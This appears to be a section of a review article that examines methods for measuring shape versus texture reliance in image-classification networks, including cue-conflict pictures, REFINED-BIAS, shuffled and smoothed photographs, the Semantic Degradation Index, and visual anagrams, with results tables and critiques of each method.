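A fair comparison of shape and texture requires both to be clearly visible. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) doubt that they are. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so a picture of an aeroplane made of clocks also has clocks all over the sky. CNNs add up evidence from every position, so they can find evidence for the texture category in more places than for the shape category.

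In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along the silhouettes of objects and left the background white, much as Baker had confined textures to the object. The 32 people tested still favoured shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly than in the main experiment, even though a silhouette carries less information about shape than the contours that style transfer preserves. This supports the objection that the textured background had raised the networks' texture scores. Geirhos and colleagues consider these pictures harder to interpret because the silhouettes separate shape from texture less clearly, but regard the results as largely in line with the main experiment.

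Another problem is that the "texture" also includes the colours of its source and often pieces of local shape. Burgert and colleagues show a boat combined with a chair texture, in which parts of chairs are still recognisable. If a network classifies this picture as a chair, it may have detected the contour of a chair leg. This matters less for elephant skin than for man-made objects such as the packed bottles, where the experiment compares one large shape with many small ones.

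Burgert and colleagues also question the human results. The icons on the response screen showed the outlines of the objects, which could have steered undecided participants towards the shape. The control experiment with the opposite instruction does not rule this out, because those participants clicked on the same icons. The icons alone seem unlikely to have produced a score of 95.9%, but nobody can tell from these data how much they added.

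Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked twenty-two people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the original pictures. They named the correct shape 78% of the time and the correct texture only 42% of the time. They also agreed much less with one another about the textures. In some pictures the shape is harder to recognise than the texture, as when elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard.

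The human score of 95.9% therefore reflects both preference and ability. Some participants may have answered "cat" because they gave priority to shape, and others because they could not identify the texture. Likewise, the networks may have chosen the texture because they gave it priority or because they could not recognise the shape. Geirhos and colleagues had made sure that the networks recognised every source picture, but style transfer changes both sources and can obscure a shape that was clear on a white background.

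Gavrikov and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models and found only 6 of the 1,200 pictures that every model got wrong, which they take as a sign of the collection's quality. This shows that nearly every picture contains at least one cue that some model can recognise, but not that both cues are recognisable, as a fair test of shape against texture requires.

The comparison between people and networks is more reliable than any single score. Both saw the same pictures, including those with clocks in the sky, and gave very different answers. An imbalance in the pictures could explain that difference only if it affected people and networks differently, as the icons or the textures that people found hard to identify might have done. The imbalance does make 50% a doubtful mark of neutrality. If the textures are stronger on average, a viewer with no preference would score below 50%, and nobody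 knows by how much.

### What a ratio leaves out

Kim and colleagues show that shape bias does not measure how well a network recognises either shape or texture. In their example, one network names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A network's shape bias can rise because it has become better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures.

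When Gavrikov and colleagues added random noise to the pictures, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 rose as high as 91.7%. Cutting the pictures into squares and shuffling the squares reduced it to 6.1%. The model was the same throughout, and the score changed because one of the cues had become harder to see. For this reason, they reported accuracy alongside shape bias. They noted that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture it would otherwise have classified by texture.

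Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which makes its calculations less exact. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell and their shape bias rose. The less exact calculations are unlikely to have taught the networks to see shapes.

Kim and colleagues also object to the restricted list of answers. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that does not allow "rabbit" will record "cat", crediting the network with a category it did not put first. For the standard ResNet-50, this makes little difference to the ratio. Their tables give a shape bias of 22% with the restricted list and 18% or 19% with all categories. The restriction has a larger effect on the number of correct answers, which the ratio also does not show.

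The score also varies between copies of the same design. AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original experiment but 26.4% in the tables by Kim and colleagues, and VGG-16 scored 17.2% and 11.3%. Geirhos and colleagues used versions of these two networks from an older software library, so the weights were probably different. Gaps of a few points between models, such as those in the table of later scores, are therefore weak evidence that the designs differ in any important way.

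### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues offer a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which no picture has a shape and texture that conflict. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, by texture.

To make a shape picture, a program separates the object from its background, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours, both inner and outer, in white on black. To make a texture picture, the program cuts patches from the object, away from its edges, and rearranges them. People then removed the pictures that had not come out well, though the main results were the same without this step. In a study, 66 participants recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, so the two cues are much more evenly matched than in the older pictures.

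The new score uses the position of the correct category in the network's complete ranking. If the correct category comes first, the picture scores 1. If it comes second, the picture scores 1/2, and if it comes hundredth, 1/100. The average over all N shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, where rᵢ is the rank of the correct category for picture i:

shape sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

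Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture pictures. Three pictures with ranks of 1, 2 and 100 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. They advise reading it only alongside the separate values.

The table compares the new sensitivities with the older score, which Kim and colleagues recalculated for the same networks.

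| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the older pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained with blended and partly hidden photographs (recipe C1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (strong setting) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |

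The BagNets work only from small patches of an image, so a valid measure of shape sensitivity should give them low scores, and BagNet-9 scores only 0.05. Across the CNNs, shape sensitivity rises with receptive field size (rank correlation 0.94), while texture sensitivity tends to fall.

The standard ResNet-50 is almost exactly as good with shapes as with textures on this score, although on the older one it chose texture in more than three-quarters of its valid answers. Both results can hold because a network can recognise each cue when it appears alone and still choose texture when the two disagree. The newer result counts against the stronger claim that such networks have learned little about shape.

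The last two rows show how much the measures can disagree. One modern training recipe made ResNet-50 much better at recognising contours and somewhat better at recognising textures, but barely changed its older score. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to mislead it, more than tripled the older score, but the resulting network was worse than the standard ResNet-50 at recognising both shapes and textures in the new pictures.

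Kim and colleagues also use the new measure to address a disagreement about accuracy. On the older pictures, ResNet-50s trained in different ways tended to be more accurate on ImageNet when they had a stronger preference for texture, but networks of different designs were more accurate when they had a stronger preference for shape. With REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50s also tended to be more sensitive to both cues, so the result doesn't support discarding texture.

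All six of the larger transformers tested also showed a preference for shape on the benchmark. Three were trained on images with captions and three on images alone. The older score had been inconclusive for the three trained with captions.

Part of the case for REFINED-BIAS depends on its designers' own predictions. They sorted 32 versions of ResNet-50 by training method and predicted which methods should increase the preference for shape. The new benchmark's results matched all of these predictions, while the older benchmark's did not match all of them. But the prediction that adversarial training should make no difference is disputable. If adversarial training does increase the preference for shape, the same result counts against the new benchmark. Some of the groups are also small. Only three networks were trained specifically to favour shape, so the lack of a significant change in their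 scores on the older benchmark is weak evidence against it.

Training that makes texture useless does raise scores in the older experiment. ResNet-50's score rose from 22% to 81% after Geirhos and colleagues trained it on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

The two benchmarks also measure different things. Each REFINED-BIAS picture contains only one cue, so it can't show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. The network's "preference" is a comparison of its success on one set of categories with its success on another, and it will be affected if hourglasses are easier to identify than brain corals. White contours on a black background are also unlike any ordinary photograph, and researchers moved from drawings to style transfer because drawings had the same problem. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs put the correct category first for 46% of their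 shape pictures and 63% of their texture pictures, compared with 4% and 21% for the older collection when all categories are allowed.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories that have no single distinctive cue, the predicted increases in shape preference were no longer statistically significant, and adversarial training appeared to have an effect. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. They may be right, but using only such categories limits the findings to objects like hourglasses and strawberries. A tabby cat has both a recognisable face and a recognisable coat, so it does not clearly belong with either.

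## Removing shape or texture and measuring the loss

Pictures with conflicting cues, such as the elephant-skin cat by Geirhos and colleagues, measure *cue preference*, which is the cue a network follows when two cues conflict. *Cue reliance* is how much a network's accuracy on ordinary images falls when a researcher removes one cue.

Removal tests and conflict tests can give opposite results. Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs of cats. The coat is clear enough to recognise in 40 of them and the outline in 90, and every photograph has at least one clear cue. The network can use either cue and follows the coat when both are clear, so it gets all 100 right. It still gets 90 right after a researcher smooths away the coats, but only 40 without the outlines. Its accuracy therefore depends far more on shape than on texture. Yet in a conflict test where both cues are always clear, it would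 classify by texture every time and have a shape bias of 0%.

A network can learn a cue and still rely on it very little. If it had learned both the coat and the outline, and both were clear in all 100 photographs, removing either one would not lower its accuracy. Reliance therefore differs from the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measured with pictures containing a single cue.

### Shuffled and smoothed photographs

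Burgert and colleagues proposed measuring how much networks rely on shape or texture, instead of which one they prefer. According to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where three of the four researchers work, the project began because they wanted to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images. The conflict test could not do this because it works only with everyday photographs.

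For the main experiment, they took 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories, 800 in total, and made four altered versions of each:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares, which are about 75 pixels wide.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so fur becomes smooth while the edge between a dark ear and a pale wall stays sharp.
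- To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". The written names removed one of the weaknesses that Burgert and colleagues had found in the older experiment, where the answer buttons showed outlines.

The table shows what share of its original accuracy each viewer kept. On the unaltered photographs, people were right 96.9% of the time and the standard ResNet-50 95.4%.

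| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a recent CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
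| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three-quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. They suggest that the older experiment may have measured this dependence, because its textures often contain recognisable pieces of objects.

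Modern training, with no change to the network's design, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after local shape was removed. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did no better than the standard ResNet-50 on this test, even though their training also included many of the newer techniques. CLIP came within about three percentage points of people in every column. Some of these gains may be specific to the test, because several of the training recipes hide parts of photographs or paste pieces of one into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles shuffling and could have prepared the networks for it.

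People also lost very little without global shape. A square 75 pixels wide can often hold most of a cat's face, which is enough to identify the animal. The 83.2% for ResNet-50 therefore shows that it can usually recognize images without global shape, as people can, but it may still use global shape when it is available.

### How the photographs and the scoring affect the result

Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Three categories (aeroplane, knife and oven) had too few of these, so they added others by hand. This selection makes it unlikely that a network fails on an altered photograph just because the original was difficult. It also favours photographs in which the cues ResNet-50 uses are especially clear, so one cue can more easily make up for the loss of another.

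In a further analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape again did more harm, but the loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as in the main experiment. This may be partly because the network now had to tell similar breeds apart, and the coat helps more with that than with separating cats from dogs. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. The exceptions include zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, which the network could often recognise from shuffled squares. One dog breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, was among the categories that depended unusually heavily on texture.

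The scoring was stricter for networks than for people. Burgert and colleagues added up a network's probabilities for all the ImageNet labels within an everyday category, and required a total above 0.5 for a correct answer. If a network gave 0.45 to "cat" and less to every other category, its answer was marked wrong. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50's score on images without local shape rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, and ConvNeXt V2's rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human 76.3%. The order of the cues stayed the same, but some of the apparent gap between people and newer networks came from the threshold.

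More seriously, shuffling also creates new edges where unrelated squares meet. To see how much these edges matter, Burgert and colleagues copied them from shuffled photographs and laid them over the originals, leaving every part of the object in place.

| Network | Grid | Seams only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4×4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8×8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
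| ResNet-50, modern training | 4×4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8×8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 4×4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 8×8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues are right that the seams don't explain all of the loss from shuffling. But on the 8×8 grid, the seams alone remove almost half of the standard ResNet-50's accuracy, which is about half of the total loss. The seams also interrupt some real contours, so damaged shape causes part of this loss. Even so, the 27.6% on the 6×6 grid probably overstates how much ResNet-50 depends on local shape.

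Shuffling also changes the contents of small patches, as well as their order. BagNet-33 would give the same answer if someone rearranged its 33-pixel patches. But if the squares in a shuffled photograph are 37 pixels wide, only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a single square. Nearly all the others combine pieces of squares that did not belong together. A network that ignores arrangement could therefore do badly on the 6×6 test, so ResNet-50's poor score is not evidence that it checks where the ears are in relation to the nose.

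### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same design, ResNet-50, on images of different kinds. The collections had different numbers of categories, so they corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

With two categories, random guessing is right 50% of the time. If a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, it still gets two-thirds as many answers right, but it keeps only (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 25%, of its accuracy above chance.

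For networks pretrained on ImageNet, shuffling the images reduced accuracy the most across five collections of everyday photographs, including Parkhi and colleagues' collection of cat and dog breeds. Smoothing the images or converting them to greyscale had little effect. Networks trained only on the smaller collections depended more on texture and colour.

The results varied more across the five medical collections. Removing colour caused a large loss in most of them, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin, but it could not affect chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing made tissue and blood cells harder to classify but had little effect on images of the retina or skin.

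Networks relied on texture most when classifying satellite and aerial images, and they also relied substantially on colour. Many of the categories in these images, such as farmland and residential areas, are largely defined by repeated patterns, so shape is less useful for recognising them.

These differences are good evidence against any fixed order of cues in CNNs, because the network's design was the same throughout. The result for photographs therefore can't be assumed to hold for CNNs in general. BIFOLD's summary states that networks trained on everyday photographs depend primarily on "shape", but the experiments support this only for local shape. The same article describes the older debate as one between a cat's fur and its silhouette, so readers could take "shape" to mean the silhouette.

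### Were the losses comparable?

Comparing the loss from shuffling with the loss from smoothing makes sense only if the two are equally severe. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods with simple pixel measurements. After a 6×6 shuffle, the average shape score was 0.18, where 1 means no change. After bilateral filtering, the texture score was still 0.52. By these measurements, shuffling removed more of the shape than filtering removed of the texture.

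The shuffled pictures may also have been harder to recognize than the smoothed ones, since people kept 98% of their accuracy after smoothing but only 76% after the 6×6 shuffle. This doesn't explain the whole difference between people and ResNet-50, because both saw the same pictures and the network lost far more accuracy. But it makes it doubtful that the network's two losses can be compared as measures of how much it relies on shape and texture.

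Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) base their objection on this problem in *Rethinking Feature Reliance Evaluation with Semantically Matched Suppression*. They add that pixel measurements cannot solve it, because moving a photograph of a cat five pixels to the right can sharply reduce the measured similarity of its edges without making the cat harder to recognise. They propose comparing a loss of shape with a loss of texture only when both have made the categories equally hard to separate.

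To avoid favouring any network, they measure this difficulty with features that follow fixed formulas rather than training. The calculation has five steps:

1. Shrink each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and take the whole picture, its four quarters and its 16 smaller blocks, which gives 21 regions.
2. In each region, calculate wavelet values, which record how strongly brightness or colour changes at different scales and places.
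3. Reduce the long list of values to at most 512 numbers, keeping the directions in which the unaltered photographs vary most.
4. Find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs.
5. Put the altered photographs through exactly the same calculation and see how much less separate the categories have become.

Separation, J, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them:

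J = (squared distances of category averages from the overall average, added up over all pictures) / (squared distances of pictures from their own category's average, added up)

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of this separation that has disappeared:

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

Suppose two cats score 1 and 3 on a scale and two dogs score 7 and 9. The averages are 2 for cats, 8 for dogs and 5 overall. Each of the four pictures contributes 9 to the spread between categories and 1 to the spread within them, so J = 36 / 4 = 9. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 6 and 8, J falls to 16 / 4 = 4, and the SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

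Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours whatever their colour. To suppress shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes the picture, bending contours without cutting it into pieces. They then compared five CNNs at strengths of blur and distortion with the same SDI. All five lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. They interpret this as greater reliance on texture than on shape, the opposite of the order Burgert and colleagues found.

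### Testing the index

The blurs have SDI values from 0.02 to 0.78 and the main series of distortions from 0.66 to 0.94, so they can be compared only between 0.66 and 0.78. Only the mildest of the nine distortions falls in that range. It has the same SDI value as a blur from about the middle of the range of strengths.

The comparison would be fair if the mildest distortion made the pictures as hard to classify as a mid-range blur does. One reason to doubt this is that wavelet values depend on where brightness changes, so moving a contour can alter them even when the object is just as recognisable. The index may therefore share some of the weakness that Jiang and colleagues demonstrated with the shifted cat. If so, it exaggerates the damage from distortion, and the comparison matches a mild distortion with a more harmful blur.

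The other reason is that Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 photographs to find the best way to separate the categories and to measure that separation. With up to 512 numbers per photograph and only 50 photographs per category, some of the separation will be accidental. Almost any alteration could break these accidental patterns and raise the SDI, even if it made the objects no harder to recognise. Measuring the SDI of new, unaltered photographs would show how large this effect is. A score well above zero would mean that part of the index does not measure damage.

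The matching is also not the main cause of the reversed result. Jiang and colleagues give these scores, in per cent, for one fixed blur and one fixed distortion, without matching them:

| CNN | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |

The blur has an SDI of 0.62 and the distortion 0.94, yet four of the five CNNs already did worse with the blur. The change of method therefore accounts for much of the disagreement. With shape suppressed, a standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy in the shuffling experiment, whereas ResNet-50 scored 72% here. The networks and the scoring also differed between the experiments, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

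The pixel measurements give the distorted pictures a shape score of 0.12, lower than the 0.18 for the shuffled ones. Based on those scores, ResNet-50 should have done worse on the distorted pictures, but it did much better. This supports Jiang and colleagues' criticism of the measurements, even if their own index has problems.

Gaussian blur weakens contours as well as fur, so it doesn't isolate the effect of texture either. Its shape score is 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from blurring thin contours, such as whiskers or the rim of an eye.

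Jiang and colleagues also found that vision transformers generally performed better than CNNs under both blur and distortion. In the fixed test, five transformers averaged 83.6% after blur and 84.2% after distortion, compared with 68.3% and 72.3% for the CNNs. The two groups differed in size and training as well as design, so the result does not show that the transformer design was responsible.

They looked for the same pattern in brain scans of eight people viewing natural scenes. For each network, they fitted a formula to predict brain activity from the network's features, then gave the network blurred or distorted versions of the scenes. The predictions generally worsened more for CNNs than for transformers. The scans recorded responses to the unaltered scenes, so this mainly shows that the transformers' features changed less in ways that affected the predictions. Because the experiment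 used the fixed settings rather than matched ones, it adds little support to the claim that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

### Gratings and dots

Another way to make the cues comparable is to build simple pictures from scratch. Kayyam (2026), who works for the chip company BrainChip, did this in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper (one that argues for a point of view) at the machine-learning conference ICML.

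The pictures were 28 by 28 pixels. In training, every square contained stripes and every circle contained dots, so a network could tell them apart by either shape or texture. The figures varied in size and position, which ruled out using position as a shortcut. Kayyam trained each network on 5,000 pictures and tested it on 2,000, with ten runs per condition. The tests used the original pairings, swapped pairings (dotted squares and striped circles), shapes without the textures, and textures that filled the whole picture.

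The networks were almost always right with the original pairings of shape and texture. When the pairings were swapped, they followed the texture and their accuracy fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam concludes that preference tests and removal tests agree when both use the same controlled pictures, and that much of the conflict between earlier studies comes from their methods. He shares the objection to the textured backgrounds in Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, and criticises Burgert and colleagues' method for leaving traces of the cue it is meant to remove.

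Kayyam's own test of texture alone has a similar imbalance. A grating that fills the picture gives the network more texture than any training picture did, while the shape-only pictures give it no more shape than the training pictures did. Kayyam filled the picture to avoid revealing an outline, and notes that removing shape while keeping texture is much harder than the reverse. The reason is sensible, but the two scores are still based on unequal amounts of evidence.

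Kayyam's stronger claim is that texture bias comes from the design of CNNs and that more data will not remove it. He says small filters favour local patterns, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. He recommends designs that represent how parts fit together or that send information back from later layers to earlier ones.

His experiment gives this explanation only limited support. He also tested a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The perceptron has neither small filters nor pooling, but it too did better with texture alone, so convolution cannot be the cause there. A simpler possibility is that stripes and dots were easier to learn than the difference between a square and a circle, whatever the network's design.

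Kayyam's best evidence that design matters comes from a CNN in which fewer units are active at once. It relied less on texture and did better on shapes, with no change to the training pictures. But the improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Kayyam treats this network as a proof of principle rather than a solution.

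If the benefit disappears when moving from squares to handwritten digits, there is little reason to expect the other results to hold unchanged for photographs of cats. In the experiment's pictures, texture identifies the category perfectly, so a network that has learned the texture gains almost nothing by learning the shape. Fur is a less reliable cue in photographs, because some cats and dogs have similar coats and the picture may be too dark or blurred to show them. A network trained on photographs therefore gains more from learning several cues. The experiment shows which cue these networks relied on when either was enough, which doesn't establish what a network does after training on ImageNet.

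The simple figures also make it hard to distinguish the use of local shape from the use of global shape. A network could tell a square from a circle by detecting one corner, without registering the whole outline. Poor performance on shapes alone would then mean that the network failed to use even a simple local shape.

### Local shape, global shape and texture

The paper's abstract, published as *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that researchers have often mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. This helps to reconcile the three studies, because the same network can rely on local shape, which Burgert and colleagues propose instead of a texture bias, and still prefer texture to *global* shape, as Kayyam concludes.

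None of the three tests gives good evidence that a standard CNN depends on an animal's whole outline. ResNet-50 usually still classified images correctly without the overall arrangement when the squares were large, and it did so for most of the pictures with heavily distorted contours. The evidence that it cannot use the outline at all is weaker, because a network can learn to use a cue without depending on it.

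Local shape and texture both matter for classifying ordinary photographs, but which matters more is unsettled. A network that recognises short contours, such as the curve of an ear, should lose accuracy when shuffling cuts them but lose little when distortion only bends them. It should also lose some accuracy under Gaussian blur, which softens the ear as well as the fur. A network that uses both short contours and texture could therefore produce both Burgert's and Jiang's results. A fairer comparison would set the strength of each alteration so that both reduced human accuracy equally, although this would still measure the network against human vision rather than against the information in the photograph.

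## Tests of arrangement, viewpoint and three-dimensional form

Shuffling the squares of a photograph breaks contours as well as rearranging parts, so a low score on shuffled pictures doesn't show that a network tracks how an animal's parts fit together. Other experiments rearrange the parts but leave the contours mostly whole, turn the object to an unfamiliar angle, or test whether a model can tell that two pictures show the same object from different sides.

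### Silhouettes joined the wrong way round

Nicholas Baker and colleagues concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that CNNs encode short pieces of edge and the relations between them, but do not appear to represent global shape. Baker and Elder (2022) later tested this with animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This kept nearly all of the contours but made the overall shape wrong. A cat, for example, might have its head facing left and its legs and paws facing right.

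The alterations made the animals harder for people to recognise, but not for the networks. In an announcement, York University, where Elder works, interpreted this to mean that CNNs, unlike people, do not see objects by the configuration of their parts.

The experiment shows only that arrangement had little effect on the networks' answers. It doesn't show whether they could use arrangement if the answer depended on it. A flipped cat still has the ears and paws of a cat, so "cat" is still the best answer, and a network could give that answer even after detecting that the halves don't match. The method also has no effect on symmetrical shapes, as Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Plain silhouettes can also hide small differences in arrangement.

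### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues made pictures that a classifier can identify only by using how the pieces are arranged. Each picture is a 4×4 grid of square pieces. For example, one set of pieces forms a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The collection has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal, including cats.

An image generator produced the pairs, starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by written descriptions. At every step, the program calculated one correction that would make the picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. It then moved the pieces of the elephant correction back to their places in the wolf picture and added the two corrections. After many steps, the same 16 pieces formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the descriptions asked for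 black paint on a grey background, so colour and fur do not distinguish the animals.

The Configural Shape Score counts a pair only if the classifier names both animals correctly:

score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

A classifier that ignored the order of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures. It could get half the pictures right by answering "wolf" to both the wolf and the elephant, but it would score zero because a pair counts only if both answers are right. Random guessing among nine animals gets both right in one of 81 pairs, or 1.2% of the time.

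Getting worse at recognising textures can raise a network's shape bias but not this score, because both pictures have the same texture and failing to recognise it adds no points.

The table gives some of the results. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, were trained to match pictures with text.

| Model | Training | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
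| BagNet-9 | Category labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | Category labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Category labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | Photographs without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Photographs with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (ViT-G/14) | Photographs with text | 77.8% |

People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose from nine icons. The best of the 86 models came close to their score.

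ResNet-50 named both animals in 12 of the 72 pairs. This is far below the leading models but well above chance, so the network has some sensitivity to arrangement. The vision transformer trained on labels did only slightly better, with 17 pairs. SigLIP uses a transformer of the same size and has nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (75.0%, against 76.4%), yet it solved 56. Replacing convolution with a transformer is therefore not enough to make a model use arrangement well. Training made a much larger difference, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the much larger collections of pictures that models such as SigLIP learn from.

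The way a transformer represents the position of each image patch also had a large effect. The standard version, which learned a separate code for each absolute position, scored 23.6%. Versions that encode the positions of patches relative to one another scored between 38.9% and 52.8%. One pair accounts for 1.4 percentage points, so the small differences among these versions mean little, but they all beat the standard version by at least 11 pairs.

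### Can a classifier solve the anagrams locally?

Rearranging the pieces creates new combinations where they meet. A classifier could in principle recognise the wolf from a few of these junctions, without processing the animal as a whole. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, whose patches can span a junction but nothing wider. All three BagNet versions scored close to chance.

This rules out solutions that depend on details up to 33 pixels wide. But each puzzle piece is 64 pixels wide, and a network could combine the edges of two neighbouring pieces by using a region of perhaps 80 or 100 pixels. That is too large for a BagNet but much smaller than the animal. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model uses relations over longer distances than a BagNet can, but weaker evidence that it represents the complete outline.

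Cropping also makes the two pictures in a pair differ slightly in content. Doshi and colleagues cropped each picture from 256 pixels across to 224, which removes almost a quarter of its area. The crop cuts into the pieces on the border, which differ between the two arrangements. The low BagNet scores suggest that these small differences don't help much.

Two other checks support the results. Models with poor scores could still name individual anagram pictures, so the unfamiliar painted look was not their main problem. When Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

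### Higher shape bias without better use of arrangement

Training on repainted photographs greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer also raised shape bias without changing the anagram score much.

Doshi and colleagues found a reason to distrust the rise in shape bias. They removed the background texture from the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, leaving it only inside the object. This raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs had raised scores on the original pictures. Maps of the areas that most influenced the retrained ResNet-50 still highlighted small, textured fragments rather than whole objects.

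Across all the models, the anagram score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so they are related but not interchangeable. The anagram score better predicted performance on several other tests. Its correlation with recognition of noisy pictures, for instance, was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Models with more training data may do better on all of these tests, so the correlations don't establish that sensitivity to arrangement makes a model robust to noise.

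### How the models combine distant parts

Vision transformers combine patches through a calculation called attention, in which each patch takes in a weighted mixture of features from the others. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2 to interfere directly with its use of arrangement. DINOv2 divides a picture into a 16×16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one condition, the researchers let each patch use only patches within one or two steps of it. In the other, they blocked those neighbours and allowed only patches further away. They applied each restriction to one layer at a time.

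Restricting attention to close neighbours sharply reduced DINOv2's anagram score, especially when applied in the middle layers. Blocking attention to close neighbours made little or no difference. The restriction to close neighbours had less effect on the ordinary transformer with the low anagram score. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the middle layers reinterpret each part in light of the others, and that connections spanning more than two patches are necessary and sufficient for this.

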